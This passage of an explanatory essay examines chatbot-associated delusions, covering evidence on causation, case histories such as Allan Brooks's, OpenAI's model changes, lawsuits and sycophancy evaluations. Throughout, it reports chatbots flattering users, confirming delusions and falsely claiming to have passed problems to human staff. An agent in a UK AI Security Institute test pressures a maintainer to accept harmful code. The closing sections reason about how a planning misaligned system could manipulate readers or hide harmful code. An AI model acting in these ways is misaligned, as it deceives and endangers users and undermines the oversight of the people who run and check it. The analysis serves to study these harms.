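All three could be true of different people, and they can be hard to separate even in one person. Alexander describes a possible cycle in which an exciting false belief keeps someone awake, lack of sleep impairs their thinking, and impaired thinking strengthens the belief. A chatbot could start this cycle or contribute to one that has already begun. The cycle may then continue even after the person stops using the chatbot, so a lasting delusion doesn't prove that the chatbot was harmless.

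Drugs and medicines can complicate a case further, as they did for the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother. One case report's title, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the psychosis to a substance and only the corroboration of the delusions to the chatbot.

### Evidence on who was ill beforehand

*The Lancet Psychiatry* published a review of AI-associated delusions in March 2026. Its twelve researchers summarised their conclusions in a conference abstract, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 15 cases from case reports, the press and early research. The cases followed three patterns, in which users experienced a spiritual revelation, came to see the AI as sentient or godlike, or believed that it loved them. These cases often began with practical use of the AI and escalated.

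Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not causing new schizophrenia. This does not rule out chatbots causing delusions, because schizophrenia is a lasting illness with several kinds of symptoms, and a person can develop a delusion without it. Allan Brooks's case fits the conclusion about schizophrenia, but he had no history of mental illness, so a chatbot appears to have helped start his delusion.

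Fifteen published cases can show recurring patterns and suggest how they arise, but they can't establish how many people are affected or which explanation is most often right. This is because journalists are more likely to write about a healthy father of three than about a patient whose long-standing delusions now include ChatGPT.

The reports to the Human Line Project give only uncertain support to induction. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues found an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder in only 5.9% of all reports, and a suspected first episode of mental illness in 44.9%. But the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among users who reported on themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, although only 8.4% had a psychotic one. Pairs of clinicians also often disagreed about whether a report described a first episode (kappa = 0.35).

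Most reports that gave a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. If harm follows changes in the product, that would be evidence of causation, but the sycophantic update was in use for only a few days. The Human Line Project also began collecting these reports in August, when people were most likely to remember recent events. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues add that more people were using chatbots.

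Buck and Maheux addressed the third explanation more directly by examining whether young adults at risk of psychosis use chatbots differently from others. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and received usable answers from 952. Participants completed a standard screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. A high score suggests an elevated risk of psychosis but isn't a diagnosis.

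People who had used a chatbot scored about the same as people who never had (13.9 against 13.1). Among the 846 users, the differences were larger:

| | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees a chatbot as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Agrees that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
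| Agrees that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

Users and non-users had similar scores, which suggests that merely trying a chatbot does not raise the risk much, although the survey included only 106 non-users and could have missed a modest difference. Heavy use was more common in the elevated-risk group, but this may be because people with early symptoms seek out chatbots, because heavy use brings on symptoms, or because loneliness leads to both.

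In the last two rows, the screening questionnaire and the questions about AI also partly measure the same thing. Someone who suspects that others want to harm him will score higher on the questionnaire and may also agree that AI gives him evidence of it, even if it never has. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that such measures may overlap. Their survey shows that people at risk already discuss these subjects with chatbots, so the replies could matter a great deal. It doesn't show whether the replies have helped or harmed them.

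### Studies that could settle the question

Every message in a chat log has a date, which gives chat logs an advantage over most evidence in psychiatry. With a patient's permission, researchers could compare the first sign of an unusual belief in the log with medical records, sleep data and relatives' recollections. If most patients were unwell before their chatbot use increased, that would count against the idea that chatbots induced their illness. To find out whether heavy users become ill more often than others, researchers would also need to follow people who use chatbots as much as the patients did but stay well.

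Such comparisons are still scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users.

An experiment could be ethical if it tries to reduce harm. A company could randomly give some users a version that is less inclined to agree with them, then compare how many people in each group develop delusions. The trial would have to be large. If one user in 100,000 becomes psychotic each year without a previous history, the group using the ordinary version would need two million people to have 20 cases in a year. Alexander's looser estimate would reduce that to 200,000, still far more than a university could easily recruit but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

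Statistics on the whole population would not depend on who chooses to report harm. As of August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues described the evidence as limited to media reports, case reports and early observational data. None of these could show that psychosis has become more common in the population, and the three research groups whose figures appear above, in Denmark, London and North Carolina, did not set out to measure that.

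Even good statistics might miss a real effect. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. Alexander's strict estimate would add one more, a 4% increase, which a new clinic or a change in how doctors record diagnoses could produce just as easily. If all the cases in his looser estimate were first episodes, they would add ten, a 40% increase that would be hard to overlook. A flat trend would therefore rule out a large wave of new psychosis, but not thousands of cases a year in a country the size of the United States.

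## Who noticed the harm and what reduced it

The first reports of chatbot delusions appeared in early 2025, when nobody was collecting statistics on them. People noticed the cases one at a time, and the person who noticed was often not the user.

In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Her son was having a delusional breakdown, and she wrote that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reprints her complaint and several others from the 93 about ChatGPT that the agency received in about a year.

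The same month, a man in Quebec emailed his family that he had developed an AI that was sentient and capable of love. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) recounts that within a week he had cut off all of them except Etienne Brisson, a business coach who he hoped would help with the project. Brisson's mother called the police. The man seemed not to have eaten or slept for days, and the police took him to a psychiatric hospital. When he told the chatbot where he was, it answered, "I haven't left you. And I will never leave you."

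Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them described a death or a hospital stay. At the end of March he founded the Human Line Project, the support group that later helped researchers find chat logs. By November it had documented more than 240 cases.

In April a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". She had read her partner's chat logs and found the chatbot talking to him "as if he is the next messiah". Others replied with similar stories about people close to them. Rolling Stone reported on the thread on 4 May, in an article that Mind Matters quotes.

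As the substitution test imagines, the teacher read the text that had convinced her partner and rejected it. She needed no special knowledge to do so. But relatives and friends can do this only if they see the logs or the user starts to behave strangely. Friends of James, the man who tried to rescue his chatbot, knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know how deeply he was involved.

### Complaints from the users themselves

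Some users complained, though often in terms that a stranger might dismiss. One in North Carolina told the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint" to update ChatGPT. Another, in Washington state, had asked the chatbot whether they were hallucinating. It assured them for most of an hour that they were not, then retracted this. The resulting complaint is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote at least part of it. Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints because the agency had removed the names.

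A user in Pennsylvania thought they had already reached the company because ChatGPT had falsely told them that it had passed their problem to human support and was contacting the staff every hour. Brooks's chatbot made a similar false claim.

According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that people caught up in conspiracy theories or distress email Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, whom it described as "empathetic" and "grounded". She therefore heard from people who still believed what the chatbot had told them, whereas a support group mostly hears from people who no longer believe it.

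James recognised his own case when he read about Brooks in the same newspaper. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls thinking, only paragraphs into the article, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me". He had no stake in Brooks's formula, so he could judge the story as an outsider and then apply that judgement to himself. Both men now moderate the Human Line Project's discussion group, which James values for the disagreement and slow replies he never got from ChatGPT.

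Doctors mostly came later, because they meet such patients after a crisis and, as in the Danish region, may not ask about chatbots.

### From the first emails to a new model

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had early signs of the problem in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These users were grateful, but Altman asked his staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

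The company could not tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Emails reach OpenAI's leaders, the mother in Utah complains, and Brisson starts collecting cases |
| 25 to 28 April | OpenAI releases the flattering update to GPT-4o and begins to withdraw it |
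| 4 May | Rolling Stone reports relatives' accounts |
| May | Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT begin |
| June | OpenAI's head of safety systems presents work on protecting vulnerable users to colleagues |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 3 October | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to delusions, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence |
| 27 October | OpenAI publishes its first estimates of how many users show signs of these problems |

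OpenAI replaced the model about five months after the emails and released an update aimed at delusions and dependence six to seven months after them. The full delay was longer, because such conversations had begun before March, though nobody knows how long before.

The first internal warning came in 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

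In April, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March, which it wanted to keep because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. The rollback did less than it seemed to, because the March version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Brooks's conversation began after the rollback.

### A complaint from the alleged victim

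In the cases so far, the harm fell mainly on the user. In April 2026 an anonymous woman in California sued OpenAI over what her former partner had done to her with ChatGPT's help. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* summarises her complaint. Its claims about him, the chatbot and OpenAI's staff are unproven allegations.

After months of using GPT-4o, the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, allegedly came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody took the work seriously, ChatGPT told him that "powerful forces" were watching him. In July 2025 she urged him to stop using it and get professional help, but he went back to the chatbot, which told him he was in the best possible mental health. He then allegedly used it to write false psychological reports that portrayed her as disturbed and dangerous, and sent them to her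 friends, family, colleagues and clients.

She alleges that OpenAI ignored at least three warnings about the user. The company had flagged him as a threat, but the next day a member of its security team reviewed his account and restored it. The account's logs contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of specific targets. He then wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's safety staff, copying her, to ask for immediate help in what he called a life-threatening situation. He also claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers at once, so fast that he couldn't read them. In November she filed an abuse report. OpenAI replied that her report was serious and that it would investigate carefully, but she heard nothing more.

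Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was unfit to stand trial and went to a psychiatric facility. OpenAI says it is reviewing the lawsuit and has blocked the relevant accounts. It agreed to her request to keep his account closed but rejected others, including one to notify her if he tries to use ChatGPT again.

If her account is accurate, the company's own system, the user and the victim had all raised the alarm by November, two months before the arrest, so detection was not the problem. The employee who restored the account had no attachment to the chatbot and no reason to believe in the cure for sleep apnoea. That detachment would not have protected anyone if the employee read too little of the log or had instructions to let borderline cases through. The complaint doesn't establish whether either happened.

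### How much the models improved

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5 on prompts written to provoke them. OpenAI had trained the model on examples that would normally lead it to agree too much, and taught it not to. The test used a fixed set of messages, so it can't show what happens when a user keeps pushing for days. OpenAI also measured real conversations in an early trial and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

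The August version of GPT-5 flattered users less but was still unreliable with delusional users. For the October update, OpenAI built a new test from conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version replied acceptably in 27% of these cases and the October version in 93%. On a similar test of emotional dependence, the score rose from 51% to 98%.

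These increases look larger than they are. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and another model graded the answers. If two equally good models each failed one prompt in ten at random, the first would score 0% and the second 90% on a test made up only of prompts the first had failed. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI estimates that, in real use, replies that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and about 80% less common in those about emotional dependence. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of replies, so experts often differ on what a good answer is.

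OpenAI says its newest models are more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the only topic for which it reports a separate result for long conversations. It therefore gives no such figure for delusions, although these have often grown over weeks.

Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and the advice organisation Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice better suited to the particular condition. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, noted that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. MIT researchers also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, though it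 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

In August 2025, a researcher who was not a psychiatrist compared eleven models from several companies in a small experiment that took ten days and cost about $100. He had xAI's Grok-4 play nine users whose delusions grew over 12 messages. One was a data analyst who began with a question about prime numbers and ended up planning to sell her house to spread her theory. Grok-4 also graded the models' replies for how far they confirmed the delusion, how much they pushed back, and how well they followed a therapy manual for psychosis.

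DeepSeek-v3, a Chinese model, did worst by far. When a simulated user said he would jump off a mountain to find out whether the world was a simulation, it encouraged him. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, typically by refusing to help with the delusional project and offering to help with something safer. Almost 20% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured users that they were not crazy. It told the data analyst that it was with her "one hundred percent", but it objected strongly once she planned to sell the house. GPT-4o also tended to push back only when the user was about to do something self-destructive, after spending several messages building up the belief.

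Kimi K2, another Chinese model, rejected the delusions most firmly and scored high for pushing back, but the therapy manual advises against confronting patients about the content of their beliefs. A developer who trained a chatbot only to disagree could therefore end up with one that still treats psychotic users badly, by confronting them.

Claude 4 Sonnet did well in this experiment but badly on Spiral-Bench, a similar test published a few weeks earlier. The researcher guessed that this was because his simulated users were plainly under stress from divorce or job loss, while those in Spiral-Bench were curious and overexcited. If he is right, a model may detect the risk to a user in distress but miss the risk to someone like Brooks, who began with a cheerful question about pi.

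| Test | Length of the conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on flattery | Replies to fixed messages | From 14.5% to under 6% |
| OpenAI on delusions | No separate result for long ones | From 27% to 93% acceptable |
| OpenAI on suicide and self-harm | Long | Over 95% reliable |
| Eleven models with simulated users | 12 user messages | GPT-5 much better than GPT-4o |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | 20 turns | GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o |

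Even the longer of these simulated conversations were short next to those in the Stanford chat logs that ran to thousands of messages.

Results from 2026, such as the test by Au Yeung and colleagues that no model passed cleanly, are less encouraging, but they measure something else. Amandeep Jutla, the neuropsychiatrist who objected to blaming users, led a study of how ChatGPT responds to psychotic content. Daily Tribune (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that ChatGPT is "overwhelmingly more likely" to respond inappropriately to such content than to other messages. A chatbot could have improved a great deal since 2025 and still show this gap, because the study compares responses to two kinds of message, not older and newer models.

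Brisson, of the Human Line Project, told AFP in 2026, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes, and that more people had recently begun to spiral while using Grok. The group had about 300 members by then. Its growth can't show whether the harm is becoming more common, since more people have heard of the group. But the Grok cases show that one company's changes don't protect people who use another company's chatbot.

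### Lawsuits and laws

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his suicide coach. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his misuse of it. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards.

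Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Brooks filed one of them after the Human Line Project put him in touch with the lawyers. Early in 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google. The father alleges that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and coached him through suicide, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

By October 2026 a court in San Francisco was handling many of the claims against OpenAI together, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more claims that month and expected them to join the combined cases. The press also reported in October that eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, had sued OpenAI, accusing it of coaxing children to harm themselves.

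Some plaintiffs want changes to the product as well as money. Rita Chesterton, who alleges that ChatGPT drove her to delusions, has asked for safeguards to keep it from validating such beliefs and for prominent warnings that it tends to support unfounded ideas, according to New Jersey Globe. Such a warning would be more specific than the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Brooks, who was 47, would not have received that reminder. China's rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026.

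### Slow correction or conspicuous harm

Users and relatives complained, journalists investigated, the company changed its model, and the measurements improved. This can be read as ordinary correction that came late. A less comfortable reading is that it happened only because these particular harms were so easy for other people to see.

Two versions of GPT-4o allow a rough comparison of how OpenAI responded to obvious and less obvious sycophancy. The April version flattered so absurdly that users mocked it in public. When one user asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". By 29 April, Altman had already promised a fix, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025). The March version was less absurdly sycophantic, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the standard model until August. Visibility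 was not the only difference, because OpenAI also valued the March version's other abilities. But it had a reason to keep the April version too, since users in the trial had returned to it more often.

The delusions that came to light were also conspicuous, because people announced sacred missions, stopped sleeping or ended up in hospital. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Relatives would not notice that someone had become slightly lonelier, or a little surer after a quarrel that he was in the right, and those effects came to light only in randomised experiments.

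How visible the harm was therefore better explains why the correction started, but the correction later reached some less visible harms too. OpenAI now tests for ordinary flattery, and it has added emotional dependence and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. These tests don't depend on a worried relative reporting a problem, but they can cover only harms that somebody has already described. So far, most of them also assess single replies more thoroughly than long conversations.

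Pressure in the opposite direction gets faster results. According to Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, Altman announced the return of GPT-4o in August 2025 after users protested its loss, just over 24 hours after the company had declared it obsolete. OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Restoring an old model is much easier than training a better one, which partly explains the contrast with the five months before GPT-5. But the people who missed GPT-4o also knew at once what they had lost and whom to blame. In October, the month of the safety update, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

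In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore and colleagues suggest that developers rely less on chance discovery by testing how readily a model goes along with a delusional spiral, and perhaps by adding filters that flag harmful conversations as they happen. They also want clear rules for what a company must do when a user shows signs of violence or self-harm, the step that allegedly failed in the stalking case. They acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle, because a filter has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few that need attention.

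## Whether these cases show where misaligned influence would succeed

None of the harms described so far required a chatbot with a plan. They may still indicate where an AI system that did have one would meet the least resistance from readers. That inference has five premises:

1. A reader protects only by standards that the text has not altered.
2. In the cases of flattery, delusion and dependence, the text altered those standards.
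3. Harmful output got past readers more often in these cases than where it was code or facts that they could check.
4. A misaligned system that can only write text would have to work through its readers' beliefs and motives.
5. Whatever succeeded without a plan would succeed at least as well with one.

If all five premises hold, readers are a weak safeguard where a misaligned system would try to influence them. But someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

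### Standards that survive

Almost by definition, a reader can reject a text only by a standard she still holds. But people hold many standards, and a text seldom changes them all. Allan Brooks believed in his formula but still expected somebody to answer such an important warning. When nobody did, he took the theory to another chatbot. This expectation helped him more than 50 reality checks inside the original conversation had.

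Some safeguards don't depend on a person's judgement in the moment. Someone who always waits until the next morning to send an angry message, or who shows her sister every large payment, has some protection even when a chatbot has completely convinced her, because it would also have to talk her out of the rule. Employers use the same idea when they require a second signature.

Readers can also be manipulated when their standards are intact. Some of the young adults whom Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised manipulation but accepted it because it was comforting. The premise therefore holds only as a matter of degree. The more of a reader's standards a text changes, the fewer ways she has to notice that something is wrong.

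### What the text changed

The best evidence that text changed readers' standards concerns flattery. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned who got a flattering reply, so the replies must have caused the difference in how right people thought they were. The evidence on delusions is mostly logs and case histories, from which we can't tell how much the users would have come to believe on their own.

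A chatbot can also do harm by leaving a reader's beliefs unchanged. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs, which learn from examples to sort data into two groups. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They used a chatbot instructed to support the user's ideas for one program and a chatbot without that instruction for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on what the student seemed to have misunderstood.

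The students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after using each chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Where they had started out wrong, the correcting chatbot improved their ratings, but the flattering one did not change them significantly. Neither chatbot significantly affected beliefs that were already right. Flattery made a significant difference to how sure the students were, but not to how many statements they judged correctly.

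Flattery thus harmed these students by leaving their existing misconceptions uncorrected, but it gave them no new ones. Delusional conversations seem to go further, because the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs added claims of their own.

Correction did not always work either, because readers can reject good answers as well as bad ones. The correcting chatbot rightly told one student that the program was overfitting, which means memorising its examples instead of learning a general rule. The student dismissed this and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

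### How often bad answers get through

To compare persuasive text with faulty code or false facts, researchers would need to know what share of the harmful answers readers accepted in each case. No known study measures both rates.

The experiment by Bo and colleagues comes close. They measured how far each student had repaired the program:

relative improvement = (student's score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

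A result of 0% means the program was no better than before, and 100% means it did as well as one with all four errors fixed. Students averaged 49.29% with the correcting chatbot and 4.78% with the flattering one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely. The researchers also reviewed each student's work step by step and found that students spent about 47% of it following unhelpful advice with the flattering chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one.

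This result may have come about because the flattering chatbot gave students more bad advice to filter, not because they were worse at filtering it. It is therefore not clear evidence that flattery gets past readers more easily than plain mistakes do. The students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots, and relied on the two about equally often, but the advice differed. On 80 test questions that contained a misconception, a model acting as judge rated the correcting chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the flattering chatbot's 23%.

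The experiment also shows that flattery can affect coding work. The students could check their program's performance as they went, yet 17 of the 24 did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. Some blamed the worse answers on their own questions. One student followed a useless suggestion through several rounds of repairs and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

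Readers can accept plain errors at a high rate. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Without telling the participants, the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

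The project included three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Both researchers work at Wharton, the business school that published the article. The table gives the approximate results from PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

| Help available | Participants' accuracy |
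|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot with the right answer | 71% |
| Chatbot with a wrong answer | 31% |

In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat followed right answers more than 90% of the time and wrong ones about 80% of the time. So at most about 20% of those who saw a wrong answer solved the puzzle. About 46% would have solved it without the chatbot, if they were as able as the other participants. On that assumption, more than half of those who could have solved it alone followed the chatbot's wrong answer instead. This happened without flattery or weeks of befriending. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence, although about half its answers were wrong.

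For harm to beliefs, the nearest figure comes from Claude's users. About 10% of conversations with at least moderate potential for distorting beliefs showed signs that the user had adopted the distortion. The gap between this figure and the 80% doesn't refute the claim that readers miss this kind of harm more often, because the two can't fairly be compared. The 10% leaves out everyone who believed Claude and didn't mention it, and the 80% covers only people who had chosen to ask for help with a puzzle that had little bearing on their lives.

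A later result from the puzzle experiments is more useful. Wharton Executive Education reports that participants became far more likely to override wrong advice when the researchers rewarded accuracy and told them immediately whether each answer was right.

Brooks had good reason to check and did so repeatedly, but the feedback came from the chatbot that had misled him. A faulty program eventually crashes, and a judge looks up an invented court decision, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may never get any feedback on its answer. Persuasive text may therefore get past readers no more often than other bad text, but go undetected for longer. This claim is weaker than the premise, but more plausible on present evidence.

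An experiment could test the stronger claim that people are worse at catching errors that agree with what they already believe or want than at catching other errors. Researchers would give each participant a set of wrong answers, half of them agreeable in this way, and reward accuracy. If participants still accepted the agreeable errors more often, the result would support the claim.

### Harm that a reader cannot see

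A system that can only write text can harm people without winning them over. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building AI much more capable than people, with anything like current methods, would lead to human extinction. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay on the book's website, lists the case of a man who changed his diet on ChatGPT's advice and developed a rare illness. When he arrived at the emergency room, he was so paranoid that he was reluctant to accept treatment.

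The harm went through the man's beliefs only in the trivial sense that he had to believe the diet was sound. His motives and judgement did not have to change. He lacked the knowledge to see the danger, as a programmer might overlook one harmful line of code among 2,000. A misaligned system could write such a line, so the premise that it would have to influence its readers' beliefs and motives is false as stated.

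A hidden danger can get a person to take a step, such as running a program, but it can't make him want to keep the program running, hide it from his colleagues or argue against switching it off. For that the system would need his willing help, like the help users of GPT-4o gave when they campaigned for its return. Code also goes through other checks, such as automated tests and a colleague's review, which don't depend on how the first reader feels about the chatbot. The better these checks are, the more a system would depend on someone who can waive them.

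The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, although nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. The institute credits human judgement, good security practice and caution about AI-generated code with limiting the damage in its tests, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

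The maintainer's position probably helped as well. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, so refusing is part of the job, and doing nothing leaves the software as it was. The pressure also came from strangers rather than from a companion of several months. Most importantly, the maintainer could examine the code, which the pressure could not change, while a user whose chatbot assures him that he has a mission has only that assurance to examine.

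This is also the only case here in which a system deliberately tried to influence a real person to get something done. It failed, while chatbots with no discernible aim convinced people that they had changed mathematics. But a single refusal by an experienced reviewer can't establish that planned influence is weaker. AISI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it does not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

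### Why chatbots fed delusions without a plan

In an August 2025 essay on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models "don't appear to be strategic about causing as much psychosis as possible". They suggest that a strategic chatbot that had won over a hedge fund manager might have got him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

They are troubled that chatbots act against principles they can state. Asked in general terms, a chatbot will agree that nobody should feed a delusion and can explain how to avoid it, but in a long conversation it tells the user that he is brilliant. They compare this to a man called John, who agrees that flattering a friend on the verge of psychosis is harmful and does it anyway. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if he helps other people and his friends were already fragile. They also point out that sycophancy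 persisted for months while the companies tried to stop it. In their view, training produces drives that are only loosely connected to what the developers intended.

The comparison with John assumes that the same agent holds the knowledge and does the flattering. But a language model's behaviour depends far more on the text in front of it than a person's does. Gemini, for example, rejected Brooks's theory in a fresh conversation but went along with such ideas in a long one. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is their point, since knowledge that disappears after 200 messages is a weak safeguard.

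OpenAI has since reported large improvements. These don't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because they expected companies to suppress the symptom with patches while the cause produced odd behaviour elsewhere. A better test would be whether models that have learned not to confirm delusions do something equally harmful in situations their training didn't cover.

They are more cautious about healthy readers. Some people in their examples had no history of mental illness, which they call "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI could manipulate healthy people. Their main argument does not depend on this evidence, because John's behaviour would be alarming even if all his friends had been ill.

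John David Pressman, who writes about the behaviour of language models, gives more ordinary causes. Users are lonely and talk to the chatbot alone. Its memory lets it work personal details into a delusion. Many users can't tell the program's real features from ones the model has made up, such as a search it never ran. Others have heard that chatbots are mere statistics, and are badly shaken when one seems to show emotion. Pressman also sees signs of a moral panic, since among more than 100 million daily users, some will have a first psychotic episode around the time they start using ChatGPT, whatever it writes.

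He does think the flattery is real, and he attributes it to training on human feedback, in which users can reward only what they can judge immediately. Advice that helps someone get her way today but loses her a friend next year gets a good rating and no later penalty. He suggests asking users for new ratings after days, weeks and months, and letting other people review some conversations.

Delayed ratings would have identified the users who regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, but not those who still held the false beliefs Claude had confirmed, so the outside reviewers matter more. If chatbots kept reinforcing delusions with both measures in place, Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation would look stronger than Pressman's.

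A third view is that the training succeeded at the wrong objective. Developers wanted enthusiastic, friendly chatbots, and users rewarded them, much as people reward games and news feeds they later wish they had used less. On this view, the models came fairly close to what people value, but the remaining gap does more damage as models become more capable. This fits OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update. It explains the chatbots' agreement and praise well, but it is less convincing about those that told users about spirals and awakening, because few raters can have asked for that.

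On the third view, these cases also offer only limited lessons about misaligned systems. A chatbot that pleases people too much can be detected by its effects on them. A capable system that concealed its aims might show none of these signs, so developers could learn to fix flattery without being any better prepared for such a system.

### What a plan would add

A system with a plan could do everything a chatbot without one does, and could also choose when to do it. But it could still produce delusions without achieving its purpose, because sycophancy takes users further in the direction they already lean. If it only flattered users, it would end up with many people convinced of different things.

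A planner would have to push in one direction, which makes a bot far more effective in the model by Chandra and colleagues. When their truthful bot always flatters, an undecided, trusting user has about a 15% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim, partly because the bot pulls her back towards the truth until her belief in the falsehood passes about 71%. If the bot instead reported a fact supporting the false claim whenever it had found one, whatever she said, her calculated chance of reaching 99% within 100 rounds would be about 98% with the same settings.

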